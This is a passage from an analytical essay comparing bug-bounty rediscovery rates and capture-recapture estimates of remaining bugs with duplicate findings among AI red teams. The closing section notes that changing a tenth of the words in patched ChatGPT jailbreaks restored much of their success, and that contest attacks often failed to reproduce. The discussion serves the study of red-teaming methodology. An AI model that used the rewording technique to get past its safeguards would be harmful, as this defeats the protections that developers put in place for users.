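Record-keeping has a large effect on measured rediscovery rates. OpenSSL has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only two rediscovered vulnerabilities out of 57. Herr and colleagues treated people whose names were joined by "and" in OpenSSL's credits as collaborators, and those whose names were joined by "&" as separate discoverers. The records also miss the best-known rediscovery, the Heartbleed vulnerability. Two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's page credits only one.

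These rates differ from a duplicate rate. If red teams A and B find 60 and 50 flaws and share 30, the duplicate rate is 50% for A and 60% for B, but Herr and colleagues would divide the 30 by all 80 distinct flaws and get 37.5%. Their 12.7% also pools reports from many hunters who may have searched for very different lengths of time, so it is not evidence that a typical pair of hunters overlaps very little.

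A higher rediscovery rate doesn't mean that fewer bugs are left to find. Herr and colleagues cite a simulation by HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT in which rediscovery was about 9% in immature software and under 1% in mature software. The simulation's methods were unpublished, so the figures deserve little weight, but the direction is plausible because new programs have many easy bugs, which everyone finds first.

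### Payment rules and fixes

Many bug bounties pay only the first person to report a bug, which discourages later reports and gives hunters a reason to search where others have not. Ablon and Bogart cite research in which hunters often switched products in search of the quickest payout. They may have been avoiding products that many others were searching, or they may have had other reasons, such as running out of easy bugs.

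Suppose a program has 100 bugs and two independent hunters each find 40, of which they share 16. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 16, or 100, which is correct. If the second hunter learns that eight of the shared bugs have already been reported and leaves them out, the records show 40 and 32 bugs with eight in common, and the estimate rises to 160. The estimate also rises when hunters avoid searching the same areas, as it does with any negative dependence between their findings.

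Herr and colleagues report that some hunters do the opposite and submit the same bug under several names. If the first hunter resubmits ten other bugs under an alias and the developer credits them to the second hunter, the records show 40 bugs for the first hunter and 50 for the second, with 26 in common, and the estimate falls to 77.

Duplicates remain common in some bounty programmes despite these rules. Bugcrowd, which connects bug hunters with software firms, gave Herr and colleagues an analysis of its records that found duplicates for 16.9% of vulnerabilities at the highest severity level, 28.1% at the second and 25.8% at the third. The most serious bugs may be harder to find, so fewer people find them. Herr and colleagues infer that their own rate, based mainly on serious vulnerabilities, understates the rate for all vulnerabilities.

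Other bounty figures are much lower. A 2013 study by Matthew Finifter and colleagues put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 4.6%, less than half the 10.8% that Herr and colleagues calculated. The difference in years could explain some of the gap, because few people were looking for Chrome bugs when the browser was new, and Herr and colleagues found almost no rediscovery in 2009.

Fixing bugs also reduces overlap, because hunters can't find a bug that has already been removed. In the Android records, 13.9% of vulnerabilities had a second report within a month of the first, and 21.9% had one within a year. If Google had published every fix after a month, most of the later duplicates would probably never have been recorded, and the overlap would have been more than a third smaller. Any estimate that divides by the overlap would then have been more than 50% higher, even though the hunters and their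 tools were the same.

Hidden duplicate reports can inflate estimates of how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. An ecologist's formula estimates the number of unseen species by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. Of the 1,798 Chrome vulnerabilities, 1,603 had one report and about 156 had two, so the formula gives about 8,200 undiscovered vulnerabilities. If fixes and payment rules had hidden a second report for 156 of the 1,603, counting those reports would reduce the estimate to about 3,400. Neither estimate is reliable, because Chrome changed constantly between 2009 and 2017.

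A fix reduces overlap only if hunters test the repaired version. The kernel documentation asks people to check their findings against recent code because so many reports concern old bugs. Two people who run an AI tool on last year's kernel can both report a bug that has since been fixed, which adds overlap but no information about the current version.

When developers fix bugs between searches, Geer's method can estimate the total number of bugs without any overlap, but it requires two searches of equal effort. In Aggarwal and Singh's example, one team finds 80 bugs and the next finds 60, so the estimate is 320. If better tools let the second team find 79, the estimate rises to 6,400, and if it finds more than 80, the estimate is negative. Reports to the Linux list rose from about ten a week to at least 35, so the method would not work there.

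Shared tools make duplicate reports more common, while quick fixes and strict payment rules make them rarer. A rediscovery rate reflects only the combined effect, so a low rate may come from hunters who search independently or from hunters whose shared tools are offset by fixes and payment rules. Bounties and fixes can't explain the Linux duplicates, since both would have made them rarer.

### How far the comparison goes with AI red teams

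Software bugs are easier to match than flaws in language models. A kernel bug is in particular lines of code, and a maintainer can usually tell that two reports describe the same bug because one repair fixes both. Even so, Herr and colleagues had to check Chrome's duplicates by hand. They rejected one because it concerned different software and another because nobody could reproduce it. A language model has no faulty line of code, and retraining it to stop one jailbreak may stop many others or only some wordings of the first. How findings are grouped therefore affects an AI developer's duplicate rate more than a software project's.

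Software bugs and AI attacks differ even more in reproducibility. The kernel developers don't count an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. Many attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's contest exposed real weaknesses but failed when the organisers ran them again. Two bug hunters using the same tool on the same code should usually be able to confirm each other's findings, while two red teams using the same prompt may get different results by chance.

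Fixes also last longer in software than in AI models. Once developers properly fix a kernel bug, attackers can't exploit it again by rewriting the attack. After a 2023 ChatGPT update made old jailbreaks less effective, changing a tenth of their words restored much of their success. Fixes may therefore reduce overlap less among AI red teams than among bug hunters, particularly if the teams reword public prompts.

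Finding bugs with AI also differs from red teaming in how the work is done. An AI bug finder reads source code, which is the same for everyone, so two people who give the same model the same file are likely to get similar answers. Red teamers usually can't read a model's internal workings, so they write prompts and react to the replies. People doing this by hand bring their own ideas, as the researchers who invented their own characters for an attack tool did. The Linux case is more relevant to automated red teaming, where teams that run the same attacker should expect some of the duplication the kernel maintainers saw.

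A new tool can also find bugs that no one would have expected from the overlap among earlier reports. In early 2026, Aggarwal and Singh report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox, which people had been auditing for decades. It filed 112 reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Some may have been in recent code, but every earlier hunter had missed any that were old. A new kind of attack on language models may likewise reveal flaws that every earlier red team missed.

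Software records show who reported a bug and when but seldom which tool found it, a weakness that also affects AI red teaming. Torvalds said people were using the same tools, and Tarreau said the tools were possibly slightly different, but neither published evidence. The new Linux rule may make this easier to check, because reporters must now treat AI-found bugs as public and outsiders can begin to count the duplicates. If reporters also named the tool and model they used, anyone could compare how often two reports match when they come from the same tool and when they come from different ones.
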